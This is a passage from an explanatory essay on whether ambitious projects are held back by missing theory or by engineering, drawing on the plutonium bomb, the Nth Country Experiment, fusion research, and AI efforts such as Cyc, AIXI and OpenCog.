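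In the spring of 1944 Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that its atoms split on their own several times as often as those in the earlier samples. In a reactor some of the plutonium absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, a heavier form that often splits on its own. Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium, had warned that this might happen. No practical gun was fast enough, so in July Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave up on the plutonium gun. The government was then spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reactors to make plutonium.

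The plutonium bomb was now theory-limited, while the uranium gun was unaffected. Implosion, which meant squeezing the plutonium with explosives placed all round it, saved the plutonium programme. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been working on this with a small group since 1943, though few of his colleagues thought it promising. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it in August 1944, and they tested the bomb the following July. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff. Many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, according to the article in The Independent, so Wigner had been wrong to think the engineering would be easy.

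A detailed budget therefore doesn't prove that a project has the theory it needs. The plutonium gun had a design, a staff and a schedule, but it failed because of a property of plutonium that nobody had yet been able to measure. The test can also make routine work look like it is waiting for theory, because more money doesn't speed up some routine work. Uranium, for example, has to stay in a reactor for weeks before it contains much plutonium. And money can buy theory. It paid for the reactor whose plutonium exposed the problem, and for Neddermeyer's group to investigate an idea that might not have worked.

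### Three physicists and a library

The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, tested how much of Los Alamos's achievement other people could reproduce from books. In May 1964 it asked two young physicists who knew nothing about weapons, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb without using any secret information. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because American officials were worried about which country would get the bomb next. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

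They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but couldn't talk to the weapons designers in the same building. To find out how a component would behave, they had to write the question down. A committee of senior staff replied in writing, playing the part of the technicians who would have done the tests in a real Nth country. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the managers kept the exchanges in writing so that nobody would give anything away by raising an eyebrow.

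The imaginary country would pay for only one bomb material. Dobson and his colleagues chose a plutonium implosion bomb over a uranium gun, which they could have finished much sooner, partly because implosion was the more challenging and attractive problem. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work said that the choice was logical for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results.

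The designers in the Nth Country Experiment, which was supposed to last a year, had a first complete design in December 1965 and a final one a year later, after three person-years of work. In *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), they admit that they kept thinking they were a month or two from the end. They would have handed in the earlier design if they had known how long it would take to reach their final level of understanding.

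In April 1967 Livermore held a hypothetical test, and then sent Dobson and Selden to brief government agencies. Nobody told them whether the design worked until after their last briefing at Livermore. It would have produced an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima, and according to the National Security Archive their drawings were detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device.

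This looks like strong evidence that by the 1960s the bomb was an engineering problem. The imaginary country's main expense was producing plutonium. A reactor and processing plants would employ several hundred people and cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, while three physicists, some of them part-time, cost very little by comparison.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists of science, doubted that documents hold everything a weapons designer needs. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can (as defined in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). A cook who can feel that a dough needs more flour has tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they concluded from the history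 of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that such knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They argued that if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important but qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. Anyone who wanted one later would partly have to reinvent it instead of copying it.

The two positions are closer than they look. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden did have to reinvent a good deal, but it took them three person-years, whereas the original designers had needed a laboratory of thousands. The comparison isn't fair, since Los Alamos also built its bombs and the Livermore group built nothing. The three had no practice in casting plutonium or machining explosives, the sort of work for which tacit skill matters most. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, also put them in the top quarter of American physicists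 with doctorates and didn't think that just any three could have done it. On the other hand, they were handicapped because they couldn't explain and defend their ideas in front of colleagues, as a real weapons team could.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, written for the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs besides physicists to build a nuclear weapon: enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions able to run a large construction project. A good design supplies none of these. One can accept the Livermore result and agree that considerable craft knowledge remains to be learned without concluding that a principle is missing.

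Dobson and his colleagues had twenty years of published research that Los Alamos had lacked, and they thought their one other advantage was knowing that a bomb could be built. Knowing that something is possible at least gives people a reason not to give up. They were confident, without a test, that their fission bomb would work, but even with the published research they saw no way to design a reliable hydrogen bomb without testing it. They added that they had once felt much the same about fission bombs, so more study might change their minds.

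Repetition is available as a test only after somebody has succeeded. It can show that the principles of the bomb were in print by 1964, but Oppenheimer couldn't have used it in 1944. Even afterwards, a failure is ambiguous. Strangers might fail because the published theory has a gap or because they lack practical skills. They can also succeed without any theory, as people did for thousands of years when they copied each other's bread without knowing that yeast is alive.

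### Fusion power and the surprises

When a project is unfinished, its failures may be the best evidence of what it lacks. The builders of a machine that doesn't work may find a cracked pipe, which means that they know what they wanted and didn't get it. In other cases, every part matches the drawings, but the machine still doesn't do what the theory predicted. Fusion researchers have had many failures of both kinds.

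A fusion power station would get its energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Physicists have known about such reactions since the 1930s, and the hydrogen bomb uses them. The difficulty is releasing the energy in a controlled way. The fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and the usual plan is to hold it away from the walls with magnets.

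In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion by heating. Sir John Cockcroft, who directed the laboratory, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain. The scientists withdrew the claim within a few months because the neutrons they had detected came from instabilities in the plasma. The machine worked, but plasmas were unstable in more ways than anyone had expected, and through the 1960s many machines lost their heat far faster than the simple theory predicted. The Soviet tokamak, a ring-shaped machine, held its plasma much better, but its results seemed implausible until a British team took a laser to Moscow and confirmed the plasma's temperature in 1969.

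Some of the surprises were helpful. In 1982 Fritz Wagner and his colleagues were heating the plasma in a tokamak near Munich. Above a certain heating power, the plasma suddenly began to hold its energy about twice as long. Nobody had predicted this effect, and physicists still don't have a complete theory of it, but they learned to produce it reliably and have designed machines around it. The designers of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, used a formula fitted to measurements on about a dozen earlier machines to estimate how well it would hold its heat.

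ITER's more recent troubles, by contrast, look like engineering problems. In 2022 its managers reported that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes and that some steel sections of the vacuum vessel were the wrong shape to weld together. Repairs would be slow and expensive, but everyone knew what the repaired parts had to be like. When the partners signed the ITER agreement in 2006, they hoped to produce a first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research begins in 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

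The National Ignition Facility in California, which crushes tiny capsules of fuel with lasers, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a failure is one of theory or of engineering. Simulations suggested that it would release more energy than the lasers delivered, and its managers aimed to achieve this by 2012. It took until December 2022, when a shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The delay came partly from flaws in the capsules and from the thin membrane that held them in place, and partly from interactions between laser light and plasma that the simulations had modeled incorrectly. A shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, though the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid each time they fire.

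As of 2026, no fusion plant has supplied electricity to a grid, and no magnetic fusion machine has released more fusion energy than it took to heat the plasma. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that has raised about $3 billion, is building a tokamak, SPARC, designed to pass that mark. SPARC can be much smaller than ITER because newer superconductors make stronger magnets, and at the beginning of 2026 the company expected to switch it on in 2027. A power station would still have to make its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature, and survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons. Nobody has done either at the scale required, so more surprises are likely.

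A project that runs into only ordinary defects may look limited by engineering for years merely because it hasn't reached the part nobody understands. Builders only encounter the phenomena their machines are powerful enough to produce. In 1950, for example, researchers had small, cool plasmas, so they encountered few of the unexpected problems of hot ones.

### The three projects compared

| Test | Champion chess program (1950 to 1997) | Atomic bomb (1942 to 1945) | Fusion power station (unfinished in 2026) |
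|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | Passed from the start, by exhaustive search | Failed for the plutonium gun, because someone had to measure the plutonium first | Passes for the plasma, whose basic laws are known, but not for wall materials that nobody has tested |
| Planning | More chips gave more speed, but IBM missed its 1992 target | Costed at a quarter of the final price; money saved time, except on the plutonium gun | Builders can cost each experiment, but not yet a working power station |
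| Repetition | Other programmers have since written stronger programs for ordinary computers | Three newcomers repeated the design on paper in three person-years | Many countries have copied the tokamak, but there is no power station to copy |
| Surprise | Mostly misjudged positions that the team could correct | One major surprise, in 1944, and a great deal of underestimated engineering | Unexpected plasma behaviour for decades, and lately many faulty parts |

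Fusion is hard to classify. The laws that govern charged particles and magnetic fields are more than a century old, so a physicist with an unlimited computer could in principle have predicted ZETA's instabilities before anyone built it. The theory of plasma therefore existed by the unlimited-computation test, but plainly not by the surprise test, because nobody could work out what the laws implied for a real machine. Fusion researchers had something like a specification of how plasma behaves but lacked a design theory, which they have been developing largely by building machines and measuring what happens.

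A project can be waiting for theory and engineering at the same time. In July 1944, in the same laboratory, the uranium bomb was waiting for material and the plutonium bomb was waiting for a different way to set it off. A project can also move from waiting for one to waiting for the other and back, as the plutonium bomb did within a year.

Ideas and resources can also partly replace each other. A better program could have let IBM do without most of its chess chips, and a fast enough computer would have made up for some of the missing ideas, though it would have had to be far faster than one that took 260 years a move. Whether chess in 1970 was waiting for theory or for engineering therefore depends on how long one was willing to wait for such a computer. Anyone who says a project is theory-limited should be ready to say which part of it is stuck, and how much money and computing power they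 are assuming.

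## What happened when researchers believed they already had the theory?

Some AI researchers have announced that they knew the principles of intelligence and only had to implement them. Douglas Lenat said so about common sense in the 1980s, Marcus Hutter published a formula for an ideal agent in 2000, and Peter Voss and Ben Goertzel each published a design for a complete mind in the following decade. None of these projects has produced human-level AI. That counts against a theory only if its supporters built enough of the system to test it, and some built much more than others.

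### Common sense, typed in by hand

Lenat arrived at his theory after two of his programs stopped finding anything new. AM, his 1976 doctoral project, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for combining them. It found prime numbers and some well-known conjectures, then produced little but trivial arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules of thumb. Lenat used it to win a 1981 tournament for designing imaginary space fleets, though he gave the program only 40 per cent of the credit. Eventually it also stopped making discoveries. He concluded that people don't get stuck this way because they can draw analogies from an enormous store of everyday knowledge, and that a machine would need the same store.

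He also thought that researchers knew how to give it one. In *Douglas Lenat*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he separated two questions: how a machine can reason from knowledge at all, and how it can do so quickly enough. He said philosophers had answered the first at least a hundred years earlier with predicate logic, a formal language in which a mechanical procedure can work out what follows from a set of statements. In 1985 Lenat and two colleagues wrote that the field had for many years understood enough about representing knowledge and reasoning with it, but that nobody had done the job.

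The job was Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984. This is one of the things it had to know, in a slightly simplified version of its language:

(implies (isa ?X Human) (Mortal ?X))

Here "?X" stands for anything and "isa" marks membership in a class, so the line means that anything human is mortal. If Cyc also contains the statements that Socrates is a man and that all men are human, it can derive that Socrates is mortal.

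Most of what Cyc needed was too obvious for anybody to have written down. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995). One of Lenat's early tests was a pair of sentences, "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To make sense of them, Cyc needed statements about death, time, war and France, and about why a general might grieve for his enemy. Anything the staff forgot could lead it to a wrong conclusion. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted, because it had a rule that bronze stays bronze when it melts, and nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

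The first published plan, from 1985, was to encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993. Most articles were a single paragraph, and a paragraph took one person about a day:

30,000 days ÷ 200 working days a year = 150 person-years

A popular Time-Life book on AI published the following year gave Lenat's estimate as 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. After that, Cyc was supposed to know enough to learn by reading, with less and less help, and finally to run its own experiments. Lenat compared the hand-written part to priming a pump.

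He soon changed the plan, because encyclopedias leave out what everyone knows. His staff began to encode what a reader must already know to understand an article. By 1989 they estimated that they had covered about a thousandth of common sense in five years. They thought the pump needed between 10 and 50 per cent, and they still expected to reach that by 1995. They would have had to cover at least a hundred times as much in roughly the same time.

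| Lenat's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 1990: Cyc will be ready to learn by reading in about 1995 | In 1995 it had a million hand-made statements and still depended on its staff |
| 1995: it will learn by reading and discovery within ten years | In 2006 an automatic method for turning English sentences into Cyc's logic was right about half the time |
| 2001: volunteers on the internet will help it reach 100 million statements by 2007 | It had about 15 million in 2015 |
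| 2015: the pump is 95 per cent primed | In 2023 staff were still checking every new statement by hand |

The abstract of *CYC*, Lenat's 1995 progress report, puts the effort up to then at a person-century. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) puts the total at 2,000 person-years, 200 million dollars and 30 million rules. That is thirteen times the labour in the 1985 plan, nearly six times the 350 person-years, and 120 times the number of rules, although many of the 30 million are simple facts.

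Liu's history calls the project a failure and finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence. Its most telling figure is the cost of adding a statement, which was about $5 from 1990 to 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. If Cyc had begun to acquire knowledge largely by itself, new statements should have become almost free. Many industries achieve about a sevenfold saving through practice over so many years. Some of Cyc's saving may also have come from a change of subject, since a bank's written rules are easier to formalise than everyday knowledge about fruit.

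The staff also had to deal with speed, the second question in Lenat's interview. Their most general reasoning procedure could in principle handle any query, but it was far too slow with millions of statements. So they kept adding faster procedures for special cases, going from two in 1986 to more than 1,100. By 2007 they had noticed that Cyc answered faster with the general procedure turned off, and in 2010 they turned it off for good. In the terms used earlier, predicate logic had given Lenat something close to a specification, and his programmers spent decades working out a design theory case by case.

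Cyc did find paying customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request for patients who had developed an infection after a particular heart operation, and Cyc was supposed to show its reasoning for each name. Lenat said that 95 per cent of the statements Cyc drew on in that project were already in it, the sort of reuse he had predicted. But Cyc couldn't reliably work out a sentence on its own, so doctors had to pick their meaning from a list of fragments it offered. Former employees have said, anonymously, that programmers hand-built much of what customers saw, sometimes the night before a demonstration, and that an ordinary database might have done most of the work.

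Outsiders have never been able to settle this, because Lenat's company published little and entered no public tests. Even Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to the approach, complained in 2015 that it was very hard to tell what Cyc had achieved.

Eight years later Marcus joined Lenat in defending Cyc. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that language models produce answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct, whereas Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each piece of knowledge came from. They list sixteen things a trustworthy AI should be able to do, and conclude that it will have to combine both approaches. This is a reasonable case for Cyc as a component, but it gives up much of the original claim. The 1980s plan was for Cyc to know enough to read, but by 2023 Lenat hoped that language models would do the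 reading for it.

Other admirers of Lenat have drawn similar conclusions. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, calls him the first person to try really hard to make this kind of AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but thinks Cyc showed the need for more than logic. Some researchers still share Lenat's goal. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, want the field to build a new general store of knowledge.

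This evidence suggests that the failure was mainly in the theory. Lenat got several times the labour he had asked for, his company stayed solvent, and its staff wrote far more statements than the plan required. But Cyc never moved from storing knowledge to acquiring it. In 1991 Lenat expected learning to take off at about ten million statements, and Cyc passed that number without this happening. A defender could still say that Cyc's 30 million statements aren't enough, because Lenat thought a typical person knows 100 million. At its historical rate of growth, doubling about every six years, Cyc would reach that number in the early 2030s.

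### An ideal agent in one line

Hutter took the opposite approach and began with no facts about the world. His agent, AIXI, takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and tries to maximize its total reward over its lifetime. To decide what to do, it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. In the formula below, curly brackets show what each operation ranges over.

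aₖ = arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, m | The number of the present step, and of the last step in the agent's life |
| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | The action at step k, and the observation and reward that follow it |
| Σ{oₖrₖ} | Add up over every observation and reward that might follow |
| max, arg max | The highest value that any action gives, and the action that gives it |
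| … | Repeat the same pair of operations for each step in between |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | All the reward from now to the end |
| q | A program that might be running the world: it takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards |
| U | A fixed computer, able to run any program, on which each q runs |
| Σ{q} | Add up over every q that, when U runs it with the actions a₁ to aₘ, puts out exactly the observations and rewards from step 1 to step m |
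| ℓ(q) | The length of q in binary digits, so that each extra digit halves the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) |

AIXI's formula looks ahead, as Shannon's chess program did. But Shannon's program evaluated each move by the opponent's strongest reply, while AIXI takes a weighted sum over everything the world might do.

A small example shows how the weights work. An agent has two levers and one pull left. It has pulled the left lever three times and received a reward of 1 each time. Suppose only two programs fit this history (in reality there would be infinitely many). Program A is 10 digits long and always gives a reward of 1 for the left lever and nothing for the right. Program B is 12 digits long and gives 1 for the left lever on the first three pulls. After that, it gives nothing for the left and 5 for the right.

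The weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), so A counts for four times as much as B. Taken as shares, they are 0.8 and 0.2.

Left lever: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Right lever: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.0

The agent pulls the right lever, even though it puts the odds of getting nothing at four to one, because the prize is big enough to justify the gamble. If B were one digit longer, the odds would be eight to one. The left lever would then be worth 0.89 and the right one 0.56, so the agent would pull the left.

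No computer can carry out the full calculation. Some candidate programs run forever without producing the next observation, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. A computer could improve its estimate of the sum by running the candidates for longer, but there would be no way to tell how close the estimate was. Strictly speaking, AIXI therefore fails even the unlimited-computation test, unless "unlimited" means infinite. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs of up to l digits and runs each for at most t steps, but it takes about t × 2^l steps for every decision. If l is 1,000, which is about two lines of text, 2^l is roughly 10^301.

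Hutter argued that his theory reduced the conceptual problem of AI to a problem of computation. Goertzel and Pennachin were more cautious. In their edited collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), they describe his work as a meaningful formal statement of the ultimate goal, but not in itself a practical approach to designing anything.

Hutter later helped find a gap in the formal statement as well. A program's length depends on its language, and so on the choice of U. This doesn't matter much in the long run for an agent that only predicts, since its observations will reveal a bad starting assumption. But an agent that acts may never make the observations it needs, as Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Suppose somebody picks a U on which by far the shortest program gives a reward of 1 for each pull of the left lever, but gives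 no further reward once the right lever is pulled. AIXI will pull the left lever for the rest of its life, and because it never tries the right one, it never learns whether that program was wrong. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable way of behaving, however foolish, some choice of U makes AIXI stick to it as long as the reward it expects stays above a set level.

They also undermined one sense in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal, which is that no other agent does at least as well in every possible world and better in some. They showed that this is true of every agent. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, which depends on the choice of U. Somebody would have to choose a U that suits the world the agent will operate in, and the formula provides no way to make that choice.

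### What happens when AIXI runs

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, which describes a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors, which forecast the next binary digit from a limited number of recent ones. A method from data compression can average over this family quickly. They also sampled possible futures at random, which is what "Monte Carlo" refers to, instead of considering every one as AIXI would. The sampling concentrated on actions that had turned out well in earlier samples.

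Nobody gave the program the rules of the games it played. It learned noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker, several small mazes, and how to beat a predictable opponent at rock, paper, scissors. The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only a little of the maze. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating the pill that makes them edible. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

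This was a real achievement for one program, though Veness and colleagues chose some of its settings separately for each game. In an online discussion of AIXI, one contributor said the rest was a matter of computing power. The contributor believed that a poor but genuine AGI already existed, and that making it useful or dangerous would take only further engineering. They compared its position to that of quantum physics when the theory was new, less than a century before everyday electronics depended on it.

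A sceptic replied that the same method could raise the dead. A loop that went through every possible brain would eventually produce the brain of everyone who has ever died. Those people were all alive once, so it must be possible for them to be alive, and only computing power is missing. The sceptic said that people who have no idea how to do something can always write a loop. Another critic argued more generally that anything can be described as something else plus the difference between the two, but that the difference is sometimes the whole problem.

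Comparing AIXI to a loop over every possible brain is a little unfair. The loop wouldn't bring your grandmother back, even on an infinite computer, because it has no way to tell which brain was hers. AIXI can choose among its candidate programs, because it drops any whose output doesn't match what the agent observes. One of its defenders cited this in arguing that Hutter had turned a vague question about intelligence into a definite one about predicting sequences, where researchers can measure their progress. That is useful, but researchers still need to know how to make progress. The sceptic replied that any mathematical method able to do AIXI's calculations efficiently would itself have to be extremely intelligent before the agent using it was as clever as a chimpanzee.

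The Monte Carlo version supports the sceptic on this point. A faster computer would let it sample more futures and take account of more digits, but it would still be choosing from a family of predictors that depend only on the recent past. Adding computers would not expand that family to the set of all programs. Researchers would have to invent richer families that a machine can still search in a reasonable time, which is theoretical work. Nobody working on AIXI reached the stage at which only engineering remained, so the engineering didn't fail.

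The optimistic contributor did expect that it would be years or decades before an agent could write an essay. Language models can now write essays, and developers train them largely by having them predict the next piece of text, which is at least the kind of problem AIXI's defenders had pointed to. But the developers didn't build these models by making Hutter's formula more efficient.

### The right design

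Voss and Goertzel thought AI lacked a good overall design. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) wrote that "given the right design, current hardware/ software technology is adequate" for building practical AGI systems. He believed general intelligence consists of a limited number of closely connected parts, and he expected the solution to look rather obvious in retrospect.

Voss's design had senses, ways of acting, and a single network that would store all its knowledge and skills as patterns. The system would select which data to attend to and learn continuously from experience, mostly without a teacher. It would have no database of facts like Cyc's, because he thought an AGI able to learn would make most of that effort a waste. He wanted to reach roughly the level of an animal first and leave language, logic and abstract thought for later. Once the system understood its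 own design well enough, it would start to improve that design.

Voss said a prototype was already working, but he left out some details of the algorithms because they belonged to his company. Readers therefore could not repeat his work or find where it might go wrong. He later founded companies that sold automated assistants for phone calls and online chat. These products are useful, but they are a long way from a machine that can learn anything.

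Goertzel has published far more detail. His company Webmind tried to build a thinking machine in the 1990s and closed in 2001 when the money ran out. He then designed a system called Novamente with Cassio Pennachin and others, and in 2008 released part of its code as the basis of OpenCog, a project anyone could join. The design combines probabilistic reasoning, a method for evolving small programs, a search for patterns in data, language processing, and a mechanism that divides the computer's resources among them. They all work on one shared store of knowledge. The central idea, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy, is that when one process gets stuck, the others should be able to help.

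He also gave a date, in a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", meaning a time when machines smarter than people transform the world for the better. The title continued "If We Really, Really Try". In the preface to their 2007 collection, Goertzel and Pennachin describe research on AGI as "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". They also admit that none of the designs in the book is presented as a complete solution, and that they had heard estimates from serious scientists ranging from five years to centuries.

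Ten years later, in 2016, neither the OpenCog project nor anyone else had built human-level AI. People had used OpenCog and its predecessor to look for patterns in genetic data and to control animals and other characters in virtual worlds. By 2023 Goertzel and his colleagues were rewriting OpenCog from the ground up as a new version called Hyperon.

### Programs that nobody finished

*Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) had already described what can go wrong with projects like these. Drew McDermott, then a young AI researcher, included himself among the guilty. Among other things, he criticized the sentence "only a preliminary version of the program was actually implemented", which he found in too many reports.

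A student writes version I of a program, which handles a few examples, and sees why it fails on the rest. The student then works out what version II would need, describes it in a thesis almost as if it existed, takes the degree and leaves. McDermott complained that people treat knowing the faults of version I as if it were the same as having written version II. The next student can't easily take up the problem, because it looks solved and the thesis leaves out the difficulties that its author never reached. McDermott wanted researchers to report only on the version they had running, so that progress would be real even if it seemed slower.

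An unbuilt design is weak evidence for its theory because, on paper, each part does whatever the author says it does. Gaps appear when a programmer tries to write the parts, as they did with the chess program that was supposed to choose moves by their "ideal goodness". McDermott also warned against naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hopes they will have. If a programmer calls a procedure UNDERSTAND, the name may persuade everyone, including the programmer, that the program understands something. Novamente's design has a "Mind OS" and "Mind Agents", and a reader could likewise forget that these are names for pieces of software.

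Cognitive synergy makes the difficulty worse. In 2011 Goertzel argued that progress towards AGI is hard to measure because a system with most of the necessary parts may do little better than a much simpler program until the rest are added. He may be right, since an aeroplane missing one essential part may not fly at all. But if so, poor results from an unfinished OpenCog are almost no evidence against the theory, and its supporters can't use any results from the unfinished system as evidence for it.

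Voss and Goertzel have both replied that the field never gave designs like theirs a proper trial. In 2023 Voss and Mladjan Jovanovic wrote in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* that focused work on AGI had not been well funded or promoted, and that almost everyone had worked on narrow systems. Goertzel had made a similar point in advance with his condition "if we really, really try." The money he raised came late and had other purposes too. In 2017 SingularityNET, a company he had helped found, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens, but its main product was a marketplace for AI services.

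The reply has some force. Developers of leading language models have spent more on a single training run than Goertzel and Voss have probably had in their whole careers, so it would be unfair to say that anyone has tested the two men's designs and shown that they fail. It is therefore still unknown whether theory or engineering held them back. But Cyc had a generous budget and still did not fulfill its central promise, and when a project has no working version and no agreed estimate of its cost, its supporters can always say that it needed more money.

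Funders also had a reason to hesitate, because the designs produced little they could see in the meantime, while other methods could show results on a small budget. In 2012, three researchers in Toronto used two gaming graphics cards to train a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies soon began to pay for bigger networks.

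## Is there a short theory of intelligence to be found?

Lenat tried to reach intelligence through millions of separate facts and Hutter through a single formula. Neither approach has produced human-level AI, but the failure of a long theory isn't evidence for a short one, or vice versa. Nobody has found a compact design theory of intelligence, and we don't know whether one exists.

### Clean theories and messy ones

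David Marr, who studied vision at MIT, thought that only some problems have a clean theory. In *Artificial Intelligence—A Personal View*, Marr (1977) separated what a machine computes, and why, from how it does so. He called the "what and why" the theory of a computation. Fourier analysis, for example, breaks a signal such as a musical chord into pure tones. The mathematics defines the answer, and an engineer can compute it with a fast algorithm on a digital computer or by passing light through lenses. Marr wrote that once somebody has worked out the theory of a computation, nobody has to do it again, even if others later find faster algorithms.

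Marr said that a problem of this sort has a Type 1 theory. But sometimes many processes solve a problem by acting at once, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". He called this a Type 2 theory, and his favourite candidate was protein folding. A protein is a long chain that folds itself into a particular shape. Many forces act on it, but only a few are decisive at any moment. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so it will fail if most forces are crucial at some stage of the folding.

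Later results support this example. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It used a neural network trained on the known structures, and nobody extracted a short theory of folding from it.

Marr suspected that parts of human vision have no short theory. To pick out an object from its background, the eye and brain may use a mixture of tricks that evolution added one at a time, each relying on some fact about how matter holds together. His most instructive example was texture. Béla Julesz had proposed a simple statistical rule for when people can tell two textures apart at a glance, based on how the brightness of pairs of points varies together. Julesz then found patterns that differ in this respect but look the same. Marr preferred his own, messier list of processes, and warned that a short rule can predict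 well without describing the processes that produce the result. He thought English grammar might also lack a deep principle and be just a set of conventions for turning a complicated thought into a string of words.

On intelligence as a whole, Marr reported that many researchers expected to find at least one important principle, and probably several, about how to organise knowledge. He illustrated the problem with two sentences. In one, a fly buzzes irritatingly on a window-pane, and in the other, John picks up a newspaper. Readers guess at once that John means to kill the fly. To guess this, they must think of the newspaper as something light, flat and flexible as well as something to read, and they couldn't have known beforehand which description they would need. Marr expected a fairly respectable theory of this to emerge, but nobody had yet stated the problem precisely.

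Marr also explained why the dispute is so hard to end. Finding a clean theory would settle it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Even if a large program works, its hundreds of small programming decisions may obscure a simple theory. If the program works badly, as Cyc often did, it has little to recommend it, because working is the only virtue it might have. He added that there is a spectrum between his two types, so a theory of intelligence could be clean in some places and messy in others.

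### What fits in a genome

People who expect a short theory often point to DNA. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record because it is one of four possibilities.

3.1 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 digits = 6.2 × 10^9 binary digits

6.2 × 10^9 ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes, or 775 megabytes

Everybody has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little information. So any design for a brain that people inherit in their DNA fits in 775 megabytes. Much of the genome seems to do nothing important, or to concern other organs. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the part describing the brain would compress to 25 megabytes, which he compared to a million lines of code. The programmer John Carmack, who started a company in 2022 to build AGI, expects AGI to take only tens of thousands of lines.

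The genome and Kurzweil's compressed version of it are small for software but long for a theory. A 100,000-word novel takes up about 0.6 megabytes, so the genome is as long as 1,300 novels and the compressed version is as long as 40. An upper limit of that size allows for a short theory but doesn't show that one exists. Even a short theory could be hard to find, as Turing showed with a small program that nobody could work out from its replies.

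The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used the same arithmetic in 2019, in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, but drew a different conclusion. The brain has around 10^11 nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 in all. It takes 37 binary digits to say which of 10^11 cells a connection goes to, so a full wiring list would need

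10^14 connections × 37 digits = 3.7 × 10^15 binary digits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, a gap Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections, so its genome has plenty of room to list them all. Human DNA can't list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them, and the same rules must be used many times.

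Zador thinks the genome encodes more than a general method for learning from experience. A foal walks within hours of birth and a spider hunts without being taught, so their genes must supply wiring that already works. On his account, evolution did most of the learning over hundreds of millions of years and compressed the results into the genome. The rules for that wiring would then be compact, but they could also be a very odd collection, and a theorist would have to find them without evolution's enormous number of trials.

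Some evidence suggests that one set of rules can do several jobs. In experiments reported in 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed a map of the visual world, and the grown ferrets used it to see, though less sharply than usual. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how to build AI that works like a brain, thinks much of the human brain runs on a fairly compact learning method. The experiments are good evidence that brain tissue is flexible, but they can't show that its learning method is short enough for a person to discover.

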